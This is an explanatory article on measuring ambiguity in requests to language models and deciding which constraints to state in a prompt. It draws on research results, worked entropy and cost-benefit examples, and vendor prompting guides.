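*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions that help keep a list of clarifications accurate. A clarification must lead to exactly one answer, that answer must also be valid for the original question, and clarifications with the same answer count as one. For "Who made the song 'Total Eclipse of the Heart'?", the AmbigQA annotators wrote six clarified questions. Four led to Jim Steinman, who wrote and produced the song, and two to Bonnie Tyler, who first recorded it, so the six count as only two clarifications.

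People make mistakes with this method. AmbigQA's annotators marked "When did the Winter Olympic Games begin and where?" as ambiguous after splitting it into two questions. They also marked a question about who landed the first quadruple jump in figure skating as ambiguous, because the first woman to land one was someone else. Tang and colleagues point out that the original question has one answer, and that adding "woman" makes it a different question. A user who lists "compare online education with private tutoring" as a reading of the market request makes a similar mistake, because that is a different task.

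To judge whether a request for a document is ambiguous, it is better to ask whether an answer that serves one plausible user would fail another than whether the request has only one good answer. Even a fully clarified request for an investor's report has many good answers. A problem that is harder to fix is that the person writing the request already knows what they mean, so other readings may not occur to them.

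### Sampling several answers

Instead of imagining readings, a user can send the same request several times, each time in a new chat, and see how much the answers vary. The usual measure is *entropy*. After grouping the answers by meaning, the user calculates:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Entropy is zero when every answer falls in one group and rises as answers spread more evenly over more groups.

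Suppose a user sends "recommend a laptop" ten times. Four answers suggest a light machine for a student, three a gaming laptop, two a workstation for editing video, and one a cheap model for browsing the web:

H = −(0.4 log₂ 0.4 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.85 bits

This is close to the 2-bit maximum for four groups. If a different model's ten answers include the light machine nine times and the gaming laptop once, the entropy is only about 0.47 bits.

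The request is equally ambiguous in both cases, but the second model has a stronger default. Someone who edits video would get an unsuitable recommendation from it all ten times. Agreement between answers therefore shows that the default is strong, but not whether it suits the user.

In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this method on 200 AmbigQA questions. They collected ten answers to each question from GPT-3.5 and had a language model group those with the same meaning, so that a bare date and a full sentence containing that date counted as one answer. They measured accuracy with the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen ambiguous question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clear one. Entropy had an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

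*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested 16 measures of uncertainty on five models, including GPT-4.1, using 539 questions written in three versions. One version had a single correct answer. Another accepted any of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third was too vague to answer without more information.

The measures made open questions look too uncertain and vague questions look too certain. When a question has N equally good answers and a model gives each equally often, the entropy is log₂ N, even if the model knows all of them. On the vague questions, models tended to settle on one reading and repeat it, so they looked more certain than when they got a clear question wrong. A request for tips on organising a desk could therefore look more ambiguous than a question nobody could answer as written.

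The instructions may have encouraged this, because they limited the models to a short answer of one sentence, which left little room to mention a second reading. But in a smaller test on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, the measures also worked less well once the researchers added open or vague questions.

Measuring ambiguity separately from a model's uncertainty can help predict which answers will be wrong. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combined uncertainty scores with a classifier trained to recognise ambiguous questions, which improved these predictions. The classifier's probabilities often worked as well as or better than human yes-or-no labels, perhaps because ambiguity is a matter of degree.

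Sampling is harder to apply to documents. Ten market reports will differ in nearly every sentence, so a strict grouping would put each in its own group and give an entropy of 3.32 bits, while a very loose one would put them all together and give zero. The user has to group them by a difference that matters, such as the intended reader. Temperature also affects the result, because at 0 a model gives nearly the same answer each time, however ambiguous the request is.

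### Clarifying the request and comparing the answers

Hou and colleagues proposed a method that moves the model away from its default. A language model writes several clarifications of the request. The answering model then responds several times to each clarified version, and the researchers compare the variation within each version to the variation in all the answers together:

H(Y|x) = E[H(Y|x,C)] + I(Y;C|x)

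- x is the original request.
- Y is the answer, after grouping by meaning.
- C is a clarification, drawn at random from the plausible ones.
- H(Y|x) is the total uncertainty, meaning the entropy of all the answers pooled together.
- H(Y|x,C) is the entropy of the answers to one clarified version, and E averages it over the clarifications, weighted by how likely each is. This is the uncertainty that remains after clarification.
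- I(Y;C|x) is the *mutual information* between answer and clarification, or how much uncertainty the clarification removes. Hou and colleagues use it as their estimate of ambiguity.

Suppose the people who ask for a laptop are equally likely to be students or gamers. When the request mentions a student, 90% of the model's answers suggest a light laptop and 10% a gaming laptop. When it mentions gaming, the proportions reverse. The answers to each clarified request have an entropy of 0.47 bits. The pooled answers are half light and half gaming laptops, so their entropy is 1 bit. Clarification therefore removes 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of entropy.

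The pooled answers aren't the same as answers to the original request. If the user doesn't mention a purpose, the model might suggest the light laptop every time. Plain sampling would then give an entropy of zero, but the comparison would still show 0.53 bits of ambiguity.

It also did much better in the tests by Hou and colleagues. The table shows AUROCs for AmbigQA and for a second dataset of deliberately ambiguous instructions.

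| Method | AmbigQA | Ambiguous instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of sampled answers | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Asking the model to rate the ambiguity | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Comparison with clarifications a model wrote | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Comparison with the dataset's own clarifications | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The result in the last row is inflated because AmbigQA's annotators used those same clarifications to label questions as ambiguous. Still, the gap suggests that the difficult step is thinking of the right clarifications. Hou and colleagues cite AmbigQA's observation that many of its ambiguities become apparent only after reading one or more Wikipedia pages.

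#### What the remaining uncertainty means

Hou and colleagues treat the uncertainty that remains after clarification as a rough measure of what the model doesn't know. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, object that some clear questions have unpredictable answers. For example, even a perfect model would be uncertain if asked which number a fair die will show.

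They separate ignorance from chance by using several models and splitting the total into three parts:

H(Y|x) = E[H(Y|Z,Θ)] + I(Y;Z|x,Θ) + I(Y;Θ|x)

Z is the user's full intent, which the request only partly describes, and Θ identifies the model that answers. The first term is the uncertainty that remains when both are known. The second, *specification uncertainty*, is the uncertainty that learning the intent would remove, so a high value is a reason to ask the user for clarification. The third measures disagreement between models and serves as a proxy for gaps in their knowledge, which better training could reduce.

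In a test of specification uncertainty, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote five clarifications for each question, and three groups of small models answered. One dataset contained 1,000 questions about passages of text, each in two versions, with the key information deleted from one. Specification uncertainty identified the versions missing that information with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.79, depending on the group of models. On 1,971 AmbigQA questions, the AUROC was only 0.60 to 0.67.

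Clarification added little on the damaged passages, where the total uncertainty of the unclarified answers already reached 0.73 to 0.78. On AmbigQA, that simpler measure was no better than chance. The difference makes sense because the models evidently varied their answers when a fact was missing, as in a damaged passage, but often kept to one reading when a question had several, as many AmbigQA questions do.

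#### Working backwards from the answers

Tang and colleagues start with possible answers. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", which has one answer for the 1967 film (Sterling Holloway) and another for the 2016 film (Scarlett Johansson). Their method has four steps:

1. Ask the model six times to list every answer that could be correct.
2. For each answer, have the model write a clarified question that leads to it.
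3. Have the model answer each clarified question ten times.
4. Keep an answer if it comes back at least six times.

The request counts as ambiguous for that model if two or more answers remain. Tang and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ambiguous AmbigQA questions and 96 ambiguous database requests. They also tested it on 100 ambiguous questions, mostly from AmbigQA, whose readings they had checked and corrected. The table shows results for this last set. A method's F1 score is 100 if it finds every valid answer within the model's knowledge and no others.

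| Method | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling 50 answers | 55.5 | 61.8 |
| Asking once for all plausible answers | 59.4 | 68.5 |
| Clarifications, adapted from Hou and colleagues | 63.9 | 77.9 |
| Checking each answer, from Tang and colleagues | 74.1 | 68.9 |

The checks helped the smaller model a lot, mainly by removing false answers. GPT-5.5 did almost as well when asked once for a list, and on the database requests the single list scored slightly higher, at 52.0 against 48.6. Tuning may partly explain the adapted method's high score, because Tang and colleagues chose its best cut-off for each dataset and model but kept the cut-off for their own method fixed.

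On the 1,000 uncorrected AmbigQA questions, GPT-5.5 scored only 49.3 with the checks. Tang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to errors in the annotations, which would also affect the AUROCs of the other methods.

### Asking the model

The easiest method is to ask a model whether a request is ambiguous. Su and Cardie did this with 1,000 AmbigQA questions and ten models, all old by December 2026. Their prompt asked for a verdict, an explanation and a list of possible interpretations. In a separate test, they had the same models answer the questions and counted the requests for clarification.

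| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked for clarification when answering ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |

Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognise ambiguity when asked about it but answer directly anyway. The table clearly supports the second point, although the low rates may partly reflect the instruction to answer. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* found a similar pattern in 5,000 real queries to a commercial assistant. Over half lacked critical information, and in those cases models asked for clarification less than 11% of the time. Larger models were not clearly better. A user therefore can't take a direct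 answer as a sign that the request was clear.

The first half is weaker than it sounds, because most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B called clear questions ambiguous about as often as it did ambiguous ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the ten models. Its accuracy on ambiguous questions and its accuracy on clear ones averaged 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of AmbigQA's labels are wrong, so the models may have done somewhat better than these results suggest.

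Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages didn't reliably help them judge ambiguity. With the passages, GPT-4o mislabelled fewer clear questions as ambiguous, but it also recognised only 62.4% of the ambiguous ones, down from 80.3%. The passages may have made questions look answerable even when they had more than one reading.

A yes-or-no verdict is therefore of little use, but the list of interpretations can be valuable. A user can check whether it includes what they meant and whether the other interpretations would need a different answer. The list may be incomplete, though. When the models correctly recognised an ambiguous question, they attributed the ambiguity to shared names more often than people did, and to an open scope less often. In a business request, much of the ambiguity is likely to be about scope.

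Models also underestimate how much information is missing. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang and colleagues gave models including GPT-5 logic puzzles with one or more facts removed. The models almost never said that nothing was missing, but when two facts were missing, no model picked the right pair more than 40% of the time, and with three missing, none exceeded 20%. Spreading a fixed number of questions over several turns often worked better than asking them all at once. After answering a model's questions about a request, it is probably worth asking whether the model needs anything else.

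### Does ambiguity belong to the request, the user or the model?

Tang and colleagues distinguish *world ambiguity*, the number of valid answers a question has, from *model ambiguity*, the number of those answers that a particular model has learned. The question about the snake has two valid answers, but they treat it as unambiguous for a model that has learned only about the 2016 film. They recommend that a model ask for clarification if it has learned several valid answers, answer if it has learned one, and decline if it has learned none.

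This is a sensible way to describe what a model can do, but a poor guide for the user. Someone who has just watched the 1967 film would be told that Scarlett Johansson voiced the snake, with no warning that another film exists. A model might also be able to identify the older film but not name its cast. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out readings a model can identify but can't answer.

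A question about a film isn't ambiguous to the user, who knows which film they mean. In their mathematics, Vashurin and colleagues give each user a definite intent that the model can't observe. The uncertainty then depends on how likely each intent is among people who would send the same words. A request to analyse the online education market is less ambiguous in an investment bank's internal system, where nearly everyone wants an investor's report, than in a public chatbot.

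It is probably most useful to treat ambiguity as a property of the request in its setting, separate from the user's intent and the model's default. A user needs to specify more if that default doesn't match their intent. This can be easier for a user to judge than for a researcher, who has to guess every plausible clarification. The user can write just one, describing their own situation, and compare the result with the answer to the simple prompt.

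### A market report and a Tokyo itinerary

"Analyze the online education market" is in Peng's high-ambiguity category. Listing the possible interpretations supports this, since an investor, a student and the operator of a tutoring company would each need a different report.

Sampling could miss this ambiguity because a model might write a general overview ten times out of ten. Grouped by reader, those answers would have zero entropy, though neither the investor nor the operator would be satisfied. Adding "for an investor deciding whether to enter the market" to one prompt and "for a university survey course" to another would reveal the difference. If four groups of users sent the request in the proportions of the first laptop example, and each clarified prompt reliably produced the right kind of report, clarification would remove all 1.85 bits.

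"Give me a Tokyo itinerary" is in Peng's low category. The request could be for a first visit, a return visit, a trip with small children or a trip in a wheelchair. Suppose nine out of ten people who send it are ordinary first-time visitors, who would be well served by much the same plan, and the tenth uses a wheelchair. If mentioning the wheelchair always produces a different, step-free plan, clarification would remove only 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the answer.

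The low entropy is accurate for the group, but the default plan may be unusable for the tenth traveller. Entropy depends on how common each reading is, not on how much harm a wrong guess would do. A traveller with an unusual need should therefore give that need more weight than the average suggests, and could ask the model which facts about them would most change the plan.

None of these comparisons will reliably reveal a requirement that every answer omits, such as a reminder to check the visa rules.

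## Deciding what to specify in practice

It makes more sense to decide on each constraint separately than to choose between a short prompt and a long one. Judging how ambiguous a request is doesn't settle what to put in the prompt, because a clear request can still omit something important and a specification for an ambiguous one can contain redundant constraints.

### Estimating the gain from one constraint

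One way to decide is to estimate what a constraint would add to the answer and subtract what it would cost:

expected gain = w(p₁ − p₀) − c

- w is how much the requirement is worth to the user.
- p₀ is the chance that the answer meets it if the prompt leaves it out.
- p₁ is the chance that the answer meets it if the prompt states it.
- c is the harm to the rest of the answer, on the same scale as w.

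The table applies the formula to a retired couple's request for travel advice. The numbers are invented.

| Constraint | w | p₀ | p₁ | c | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn about the weather | 1 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Open with a summary | 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| Write for travellers aged 25 to 35 | −0.5 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.05 | −0.45 |

The weather warning is worth stating because the couple want it and the model usually leaves it out. The model nearly always opens with a summary, so asking for one gains 0.01 but loses 0.05. The age range has a negative w because following it makes the guide worse for this couple. A model that followed instructions more reliably would do more harm here, since p₁ would be higher. If the couple didn't care about the age range, w would be 0 and they would lose only 0.05 by specifying it.

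Stating a requirement the user does want is worthwhile if p₁ − p₀ is greater than c/w. If c is 0.05, a requirement worth 1 needs an improvement of more than 5 percentage points, and a minor preference worth 0.1 needs more than 50. Yang and colleagues found an average improvement of 22.6 points, which would justify stating any requirement worth more than about 0.22.

A user can estimate p₀ by sending the prompt several times without the requirement and counting the answers that meet it anyway. Ten answers give only a rough idea, because a model that meets a requirement 74% of the time has a 5% chance of meeting it in all ten.

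The harm is harder to estimate. Part of it is that each new constraint makes the model slightly more likely to miss the others. In tests by Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o's compliance fell by about 0.76 percentage points per added constraint. If a prompt already has ten constraints worth 1 each, adding an eleventh would lose about 0.08 of that value through missed constraints. GPT-4o is old, so the loss is probably smaller on current models.

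The formula also treats constraints as independent, although they can conflict. A 300-word limit and a detailed table for each day might each have a positive gain alone but spoil the guide when combined.

The calculation also works poorly for rare but serious failures. Suppose a traveller needs a hotel fridge for insulin. Many hotels have one, so p₀ might be 0.90 and p₁ 0.99. With w at 1, the gain is 0.04, hardly worth the trouble. With w at 50, which may be more realistic for someone whose medicine could spoil, the gain is 4.45. The result depends almost entirely on a number the user has to make up. It is simpler to state any requirement whose failure would be dangerous or expensive, and then to check that the answer meets it, since in this example one answer in a hundred would fail even with the requirement stated.

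### Writing, drafting, asking or assuming

If a request leaves out something important, the missing detail can come from the user, from software or from the model.

| Response | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes a specification | It contains facts only the user knows | The user omits needs they haven't thought of |
| Software drafts one for the user to review | It reminds the user of missing details | The user accepts wrong guesses |
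| The model asks | The user supplies the facts, so there is less guessing | The questions take time and may miss what matters |
| The model states an assumption and proceeds | The user gets an answer at once | The whole answer may rest on a wrong guess |

Writing a specification works best for facts like the insulin. But people often find out what they need by reading an answer. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, for example, junior researchers added details to their questions after seeing a report.

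Drafting software can raise some of those details earlier. Peng's tool infers the audience from the task's typical professional setting, the method from standard practice, and the length from what such documents usually contain. The answering model's defaults probably come from much the same conventions, so an unedited draft will contain many constraints with a high p₀, along with some wrong guesses. The user's corrections should therefore be the most valuable part. But in Peng's study of 50 people, satisfaction rose more with the unedited draft than with the later corrections, so drafts may also help in other ways.

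Peng's format lets the user lock a field, which marks it in the prompt as non-negotiable, but models don't enforce the lock. Separating real requirements from the software's suggestions still seems useful, because it gives the model some guidance on what to give up if two constraints conflict.

In Ghosh's small comparison, clarifying questions recovered about 55% of the checklist's gain. The quality of the questions matters, and users can influence it. Anthropic's *A Field Guide to Claude Fable* includes a prompt for the model to interview the user one question at a time, starting with those whose answers would change the software's architecture. The equivalent for a market report would be to ask about the reader before the tone.

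Whether a model should interrupt the user with a question depends on how likely a wrong guess is and how much time it would waste. Suppose the user needs half a minute to answer a question. If the model has a 10% chance of guessing wrong about a Tokyo itinerary, and a wrong plan wastes two minutes, guessing wastes 0.2 minutes on average, so the model should state its assumption and carry on. If it has a 60% chance of guessing wrong about a market report that takes 20 minutes to read, guessing wastes 12 minutes on average, so it should ask.

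Users can't count on a research agent to work out details missing from their question as it searches. With vaguer questions, the agents in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* searched more widely and retrieved more new documents. But their search terms came less from the user's question and more from the model's prior knowledge, and the agents made no greater use of the retrieved documents in later searches.

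### When details arrive over several messages

Asking and assuming both tend to spread a request over several messages, which can make the answers worse. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. They tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming and database queries, in more than 200,000 conversations. The models averaged about 90% when they received the whole instruction at once and 65% when it arrived in pieces.

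In one of the problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long it will take him to have 60. He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will probably give three hours. Laban and colleagues found that models often guessed missing details, proposed a full solution too soon and then relied on it too heavily after the user gave more information.

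Most of the drop in performance came from lower reliability. A model's best conversations about a task were only a little worse than its best answers to the full instruction, but the gap between its best and worst attempts grew a lot. A bad conversation is therefore weak evidence that the model can't do the task, so it makes sense to start again.

The model could make several attempts, with the conversation ending at the first correct answer, which made the test easier. But nobody told the model that more details were coming, which made it harder. The first message in Jay's problem was only a question about how long it would be before he was ready for the snowball fight. No model could answer that, and few real users would leave out so much detail.

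The models are also old, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro among the strongest. OpenAI says in *Using GPT-6* that GPT-6 Astra can take in new requirements and change course without losing track of the task, but it gives no figures.

Multi-turn conversations look more useful in the tests by Vijayvargiya et al. and Huang et al., where the model could ask questions before answering. This suggests the main problem is answering too early, and the number of messages matters less.

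After a long exchange, starting a new chat with everything in one message is probably safer than adding another correction. The user can ask the model to write that message, but should check that it doesn't include an early wrong guess.

### One-off requests

Yang and colleagues point out that a person's own prompt succeeds if it leads to one satisfactory answer at some point in the conversation. A short first prompt is therefore reasonable when a bad answer does little harm.

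For the market report, the user's first prompt might be "Analyze the online education market in China for an investor deciding whether to enter it." This adds the country, reader and purpose, which a model couldn't otherwise know and which would change most of the report. The user can specify the tone, number of sections and number of data points after seeing an answer.

Companies give similar advice for ordinary use. In its *Thinking prompting guide*, Google Cloud recommends starting with a simple description of the desired outcome and adding explicit steps only if the first attempt falls short. OpenAI also advises everyday users to start with the result they want, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new prompting guide tells users to stop overthinking*.

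A request deserves more care at the start if the work takes hours or is hard to undo, such as a large change to a program. The same is true if the user wouldn't notice mistakes in the result. For example, a user can easily see that an itinerary is too long, but wouldn't notice that it lacks a visa reminder.

### Prompts that serve many requests

A developer writes one prompt for thousands of people and doesn't see most of the answers. Based on the first table, a travel assistant would omit the weather warning from 7,000 of every 10,000 answers if the prompt leaves out the constraint, and from 500 if the prompt includes it.

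The decision is closer for the opening summary. Stating this constraint loses 0.04 with the current model, but an update could make the model stop writing summaries. If p₀ then fell from 0.98 to 0.40, stating the constraint would gain 0.99 − 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.54. The constraint is therefore worth stating in advance if the chance of such a fall is more than 0.04/(0.04 + 0.54), or about 7%.

In the tests by Yang and colleagues, large falls after an update were slightly rarer than that, and few of them would match the one in this example. A summary that is only nice to have is therefore probably not worth specifying. If another program reads the summary and breaks without it, w might be 3. The threshold then drops to about 1%, and the developer should state the requirement even though the current model already meets it.

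To guard against a model change without lengthening the prompt, the developer can leave the constraint out, keep a test for it, and add it if a new model fails the test. This works only if the developer controls when the model changes or runs the test often enough to notice.

Constraints in a prompt can also become harmful after a model update. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* offers developers a block of instructions for reducing bullet points and bold text. Claude Fable 5.1 already uses less formatting than earlier models, so Anthropic warns that this block can suppress structure the content needs. It also warns that instructions written to make older models use tools more often can make Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 overuse them.

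Both examples concern instructions that corrected an old model's habit. A constraint that describes what the reader needs, such as "readers will see this on a phone", should stay useful longer than "NEVER use tables", because it remains true when models' habits change.

Anthropic reports in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it removed over 80% of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) from its coding agent, Claude Code, for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. It measured no loss on its coding evaluations. This fits Gloaguen and colleagues' finding that general instruction files made little difference to how many tasks agents solved. But coding evaluations might not detect a change in tone, or a missing warning that only a few users need.

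### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google advise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all recommend clear and specific instructions, but their guides cover different generations of models. Anthropic's guide includes Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's covers the GPT-6 family. The model-specific advice in Google's *Prompt design strategies* is for Gemini 3. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 with separate guidance.

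| Advice | Company | How it compares with the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Explain ambiguous terms and parameters | Google | Agrees with the losses research agents suffered when questions lacked scope or technical terms |
| Use one prompt per instruction in complex tasks | Google | Agrees with the fall in compliance as instructions accumulate |
| Check instruction files for conflicts and say which source takes priority | OpenAI | Agrees with the tests of outdated instruction files |
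| Explain the reason for an instruction | Anthropic | Plausible, but naming the reader alone did little for unusable replies |
| Include examples | Anthropic and Google | Mixed, since worked examples lowered quality when older models restored missing sentences |

The advice to use examples conflicts less with the evidence than it seems to, because both companies recommend examples mainly for controlling format and style, while Hossain and colleagues measured how well models restored missing content.

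Anthropic says instructions work better when they come with reasons. Its example is an instruction never to use ellipses, with the explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. The explanation could also help the model with cases the developer didn't list, such as a table of symbols.

Anthropic's main test for a prompt is to show it to a colleague who knows little about the task and see whether they would be confused. This would catch a missing fact or a muddled instruction, but it could easily miss ambiguity. A colleague given "analyze the online education market" would not be confused, and would write a report for the reader they had in mind. It would be better to ask the colleague what they would produce, and for whom.

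One of Anthropic's examples shows how a prompt can become longer without becoming less ambiguous. The company prefers to follow "Create an analytics dashboard" with requests for as many relevant features as possible and a fully featured result. These additions call for more work but don't specify who will use the dashboard or what decisions it should support. For a manager who wanted three numbers on one screen, they would make the result worse.

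The guides also cover whether a model should ask for clarification or make assumptions. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models would have made assumptions, and that it can stop when the user expected it to continue. The company suggests telling it to do all the work the user has already authorised, and to ask for approval only once there is something concrete to review. Anthropic offers two opposite instructions for unclear requests, one that makes Claude act on the most useful interpretation and one that makes it give information instead of acting.

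Google's sample instructions for agents call for more caution when changing stored data than when reading it. They treat a missing optional detail in a search as low risk, so the agent should normally go ahead without asking unless a later step needs that detail. As in the Tokyo and market examples, whether to ask depends on how serious a mistake would be.

A developer who copies such instructions can add constraints by accident. One of OpenAI's sample prompts for reducing interruptions includes the line "Do not introduce unsolicited warnings, disclaimers". That line may save time in a coding tool, but in a travel assistant it could further suppress reminders about weather and visas, which models already tend to omit.

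### Testing a specification against a simple prompt

A developer who wants to know whether a specification helps can run a small experiment. Anthropic's *Prompt engineering overview* recommends defining success, and a way to test for it, before working on the prompt. For a fair comparison, that means writing down what users need before anyone drafts the specification:

1. Collect real requests and have the people who sent them describe what they need.
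2. Keep each original request as the simple prompt, and write the specification to be tested.
3. Run both prompts several times on the same model with the same settings.
4. Score every answer against the description from step 1, without showing the judge which prompt produced it.
5. Compare the two scores for each request.

The quantity to average is:

difference = S(answer to specification, needs) − S(answer to simple prompt, needs)

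S is the score, and the needs are the same in both terms. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* compares complete and vague questions this way, which avoids the uneven standard that complicates Peng's first experiment.

The description of needs should include those that the specification leaves out, and omit template details that the person doesn't care about. The developer can then estimate p₁ − p₀ in the formula from scores on the needs that the specification states, and c from any loss on the other needs. To find out which constraints to cut, the developer can remove one at a time and repeat the test.

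If real requests are scarce, a model can write vaguer versions of complete ones, but someone should check that they look natural. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* paired its generated questions with human-written ones and asked GPT-4o to tell them apart. GPT-4o was right 58% of the time in one round and 54% in another, only slightly better than guessing.

Repeated runs matter because developers can't always make current models less random by setting the temperature to 0. OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature setting when a GPT-6 model is using reasoning. In *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash*, Google recommends leaving it at its default for all Gemini 3 models. Five runs per prompt would show how much the scores vary by chance. The developer should average those runs before comparing prompts, since five answers to one request aren't equivalent to answers to five separate requests.

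Testing more requests gives a more precise result. Suppose the specification scores 0.3 points higher on average, and the difference in score has a standard deviation of 0.8 across requests. With 40 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.56. With ten, it runs from about −0.3 to 0.9, so the specification could be making answers worse.

The developer should look at each kind of task separately, because a specification may help with reports and hurt itineraries, and an overall average can hide the difference. The developer should also count serious failures separately, because one traveller left without a fridge for insulin would barely change the average of 40 scores.

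A developer who revises the prompt after seeing the results needs fresh requests for the final comparison. Yang and colleagues had 200 examples for each task and set aside half for this purpose.

The test is worth repeating when the model changes. Google Cloud warns in its migration guide that the effects of a new version are hard to predict, and it recommends thorough testing before a full switch. The developer can reuse the old requests and descriptions of needs. These should cover requirements that the prompt leaves unstated, since the model is more likely to stop meeting those after an update.
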